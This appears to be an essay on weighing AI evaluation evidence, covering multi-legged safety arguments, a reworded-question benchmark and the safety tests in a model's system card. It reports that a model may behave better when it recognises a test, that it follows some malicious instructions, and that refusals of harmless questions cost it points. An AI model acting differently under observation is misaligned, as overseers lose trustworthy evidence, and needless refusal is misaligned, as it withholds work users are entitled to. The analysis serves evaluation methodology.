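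Evaluators who have too few bad systems can make some by damaging copies of a good one. They might remove the step that converts micrograms to milligrams and see whether the test detects the fault. This is an easy way to discover that a test is weak, but it is less useful for showing that a test is strong, because evaluators will plant only the faults they have thought of.

The strong test might also have a flaw that makes its measured error rate irrelevant to the new system. Say there is a 10 per cent chance that its notes have leaked to developers, and that non-robust systems would then pass as often as robust ones. The false-pass rate becomes

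0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.108,

and the likelihood ratio falls from 45 to 8.3. Even a 1.5 per cent chance of such a leak would bring it down to 27.

Now suppose the evaluators can add one more test. They could write another strong test from the same archive of notes, but it would have leaked too if the first one did. Passing both would give a ratio of only about 10, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the leak. They could instead add an ordinary test with fresh notes, which 30 per cent of non-robust systems pass whether or not the archive has leaked. Passing the strong test and this one would give a ratio of 8.3 × 3 = 25, so the ordinary test adds far more here than a second strong test, even though it is much weaker by itself.

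When a strong test is in doubt, it is therefore better to add a test that does not share the suspected flaw than to replace the strong test with three ordinary ones, which may share a flaw of their own. In the earlier calculation, a shared flaw reduced the ratio for three passes from 27 to 3.6.

### Arguments with several legs

Engineers who assess safety-critical software face a similar choice. They call an argument "multi-legged" if separate bodies of evidence, each with its own assumptions, support the same claim. One British defence standard suggested one leg of mathematical proof and another of statistical testing. Sometimes the legs differ only in the people who do the work, which might at least protect against one team's mistakes.

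*Multi-Legged Arguments* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2003) examined how combining different arguments, or "legs", for the same claim affects confidence in a system. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) worked through an idealised case in detail. The claim is that a safety system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the occasions it has to act. In the testing leg, engineers run the system on thousands of simulated demands, and an oracle (whatever decides whether each response was right) reports no failures. In the verification leg, they prove that the software meets its specification.

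The oracle used in testing may be wrong, and so may the specification used in the proof. Littlewood and Wright conservatively assume that a wrong oracle misses every failure and that any system would pass a proof against a wrong specification. They also expect the two errors to be correlated, since engineers who misunderstand what the system should do will probably misjudge its responses too.

In their most encouraging example, either leg alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, meaning a 12 per cent chance that the claim is false. Using both reduces the doubt to 0.045, a large improvement but still about three times the 0.014 given by multiplying the two doubts. The example is also generous, because its figures make the oracle right 71 per cent of the time when the specification is wrong and only 38 per cent when the specification is right, the opposite of the link they expect. Reversing that association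 while keeping its size raises the combined doubt to about 0.09 in their formula. In another of their examples, where the oracle and the specification do tend to be wrong together, the doubt is 0.12 with proof alone, 0.074 with testing alone and 0.062 with both.

Adding a second leg of evidence can even lower confidence in a claim. Littlewood and Wright describe an expert who begins 80 per cent confident in the claim. A successful proof alone would raise this to 96.6 per cent, and 10,006 tests without a failure would raise it to 99.96 per cent. With both, the expert is 96.7 per cent confident, so adding the successful proof to the test results multiplies the expert's doubt by almost ninety.

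This happens because the expert thought the proof was much more likely to succeed if the specification was wrong. A proof against a correct specification would show that the system never fails, which the expert had given less than a 1 per cent chance, whereas a proof against a wrong specification was bound to succeed. The proof's success therefore raises the probability of a wrong specification from about 0.03 per cent to nearly 4 per cent. The expert also believes that a wrong specification almost always comes with a wrong oracle, so the clean test record loses much of its value too.

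Testing alone can reduce confidence in the same way. In a further example, an expert's confidence falls from 99.6 to 66.8 per cent after 17,921 tests without a failure, because the chance that the oracle is wrong rises from 0.6 to 47 per cent. The unanimous witnesses described by Gunn and colleagues lose credibility for much the same reason.

Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether real experts hold beliefs that would produce these reversals, and they concede that some of the figures look unrealistic. There is also a simple limit on when a reversal can occur. Let *H* be the claim and *E* the new evidence. By Bayes' theorem,

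P(*H* | *E*) = P(*H*) × P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E*).

If *E* is certain whenever *H* is true, then P(*E* | *H*) = 1, and P(*H* | *E*) cannot be smaller than P(*H*). Littlewood and Wright use this to show that clean tests never reduce confidence in a claim that a system is perfect, because a perfect system always passes. The other claim allowed occasional failures, and a system that occasionally fails would hardly ever pass the proof, so passing it could reduce confidence in that claim.

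For the dose reader, the marking program corresponds to the oracle, and the evaluators' written definition of a correct reading corresponds to the specification. If the definition confuses a single dose with the total for a day, two teams could write separate notes and separate marking programs from it and make the same mistake. A report from one team of no errors in 1,000 doses would be especially suspicious. The claim allows 20 errors, and if good dose readers usually make about 10, a perfect score may mean that the marking is wrong.

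### Repeating and rewording a question

Evaluators can also add tests by repeating a question or changing its wording. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference this makes. The exam has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with an original and three variants that require the same skill but might rename things, reorder clauses or alter the layout. Eighteen models answered every question six times.

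The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in all. By this measure the same five averaged 86 per cent and ranged from 80.5 to 92.4. Small differences on a single try became large ones on the stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind the best model on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure, although refusals to answer harmless questions accounted for 4.4 of those points.

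If every answer had an independent 97 per cent chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right only 61 per cent of the time. The best models did better than that because their errors clustered on particular questions. Averaged over all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right.

A hospital would want to know whether its dose reader makes errors at random or always on the same notes. Suppose one system has a 3 per cent chance of misreading any note on each reading, and another always misreads the same 3 per cent of notes. Both make 3 errors per 100 doses, so both exceed the limit of 2. Running each note three times can reveal the random errors, and taking the majority answer cuts the first system's error rate to about 0.3 per 100, while the second's stays at 3.

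The variants were less redundant than they looked. A model that failed one question in a family was only slightly more likely to fail the others. Among the twelve best models, most families with any wrong answers had them on just one of the four questions. Different models also tended to fail the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three questions produced 11 wrong answers in total. On this evidence, even changing the names in a hospital note is worth trying, since it takes little effort and might reveal a failure.

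Sixteen correct answers show that a model is stable under repetition and small edits, but not that the marking is sound or that the model would cope with different material. In this exam, one Gemini model marked every answer, and Gemini also generated most of the pictures. If the marker accepted a certain kind of wrong answer, it would probably do so every time, in all four variants. Kelly and colleagues had a Claude model review the answers marked wrong, and it judged that about 3 per cent of them might be right. This suggests that few right answers were marked wrong, but the review could not find wrong answers that had been marked right.

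The team kept only questions that at least one model in a trial panel had failed, so the questions are not a fair sample of everyday use either. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often models fail at simple tasks in general.

### The tests in one system card

AI developers publish the results of many safety tests in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published that September, is a good example of a set of dissimilar tests. Several bear on whether the model follows its developer's rules on harmful conduct when the situation changes. One kind of test involves prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. The last row comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the announcement of the model.

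| Test | Setting | Result for Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests | One message | Slightly worse than Opus 5 |
| Longer harmful conversations | Several messages | Better on biological weapons, worse on surveillance and influence operations |
| Malicious tasks for agents | Coding and computer use | Lowest refusal rate of the models compared |
| Prompt injection | An agent that meets hidden instructions | Similar to or better than Opus 5 on every reported test |
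| Behavioural audit | Thousands of simulated scenarios | Best score of any model so far |

These tests differ in who makes the harmful request, how long the exchange lasts and what tools the model has, but they also have much in common.

| Shared feature | Tests that share it | Evidence without it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: Anthropic chose the tests and reported the results | All five | Full reports by outside testers |
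| Setting: before release, outside ordinary use | All five | Random checks of real use |
| Data source: requests and scenarios written for testing | Probably most | Attacks devised by outsiders, records of real incidents |
| Scorer: an automated judge | The behavioural audit, and any other test with the same judge | A sample of answers marked by people |

There is some evidence of the kinds in the last column. The outside organisations METR and Frontier Design tested Opus 5.5 before its release, and Anthropic based some of its new scenarios on real incidents. For an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported prompt injection results from an outside benchmark, attackers who adapted to the model, and a live bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding weaknesses. This set is well chosen because a model might do well on the fixed benchmark after training on similar attacks, but people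 inventing new attacks for money would probably expose this.

The shared setting is harder to avoid. If Opus 5.5 behaves better when it recognises a test, all five results could be too favourable. This is a real possibility because cheema's post reported internal evidence of Opus 5.5 recognising tests.

The set gives fair support to the narrow claim that, in Anthropic's tests, Opus 5.5 resists prompt injection at least as well as Opus 5. The announcement goes slightly further and calls the new model "more resistant", whereas the card's summary says that some results were only similar. Comparing two models helps because a judge that was equally lenient to both would not change which came out ahead. But the comparison doesn't measure how resistant either model is. If an attack succeeded against Opus 5 one time in twenty, an equally resistant model would still be unsafe for many purposes.

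The results do not support the broader claim that the model keeps to the rules in every setting. It refused malicious tasks less often than any other model in the comparison, and according to the card, it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Its top score on the behavioural audit does not cancel these results. Refusing malicious tasks may well be a different property from resisting prompt injections. In a prompt injection, the hostile instructions come from a third party and go against the user's wishes, while in a malicious task they come from the user. A model that followed its users' wishes more closely could therefore get better at resisting prompt injections and worse at refusing malicious tasks.

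It also matters which system the claim is about. Anthropic ran the agent tests without the extra safeguards it applies to the released product, so the product may refuse more malicious tasks than the model alone. Testing both versions on the same tasks would show how much protection the safeguards add. For the claim about prompt injection, another fixed set of simulated attacks would probably add less evidence than a random check of real agent sessions, which could reveal attacks that succeed only when the model does not suspect a test.

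### Choosing the next test

Littlewood and Wright ask whether a fixed sum is better spent on a proof and some testing or on one larger round of testing, but they do not settle it. The answer depends on why a bad system might have passed the tests so far. Evaluators can work in this order:

1. Check the tests already in hand, by having people re-mark some answers and by running damaged copies of the system.
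2. List the reasons why a non-robust system could have passed everything so far, and guess how common each one is. The table of tests and causes of false passes is a good place to start.
3. For each test they can afford, estimate how many of those systems it would expose, how many robust systems it would wrongly fail, and what it would cost.
4. Run the test that exposes the most for its cost, then revise the list before choosing another.
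5. Stop when no affordable result could change the decision.

Suppose 400 dose readers would have passed every test so far, and 300 of them are robust. The other 100 are not. Of these, 40 passed because the marking was lenient, 30 because the attacks were weak, 20 because every test supplied complete notes, and 10 for reasons nobody has listed. The evaluators have 20 days of clinicians' time.

| Option | Days | Non-robust systems exposed | Robust systems wrongly failed |
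|---|---|---|---|
| Re-mark 300 existing answers | 3 | 36 | 3 |
| Check random doses during a trial on one ward | 7 | 20 | 6 |
| Attack by people who know the system's defences | 10 | 27 | 15 |
| Another 2,000 notes like those in test B | 8 | 5 | 0 |

Re-marking exposes 12 bad systems a day, compared with nearly 3 each for the ward trial and the attack, and fewer than 1 for the extra notes. Re-marking would remain the best first step even if lenient marking explained only 10 of the 100 false passes instead of 40, so the guesses do not have to be accurate to be useful. Evaluators might still run the attack before the ward trial if they expected it to reveal more dangerous errors, such as tenfold overdoses, or if they thought it wrong to expose patients to a system that nobody had attacked yet.

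If the dose reader fails at any stage, the evaluators can spend the remaining days finding out why. If it passes the first three stages, they will have used the whole budget. Assuming that no system fails more than one of these stages, 276 robust and 17 non-robust systems would pass all three, so the probability that the dose reader is robust would rise from 0.75 to 0.94. Spending eight days on the extra notes would have raised it only to 0.76.

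Of the 17 bad systems that remain, 8 passed for reasons missing from the list (the ward trial exposed 2 others like these). Even perfect tests for every listed reason would therefore raise the probability only to about 0.97. A hospital that insisted on 0.99 would do better to have pharmacists keep checking the doses than to pay for more tests of the same faults.
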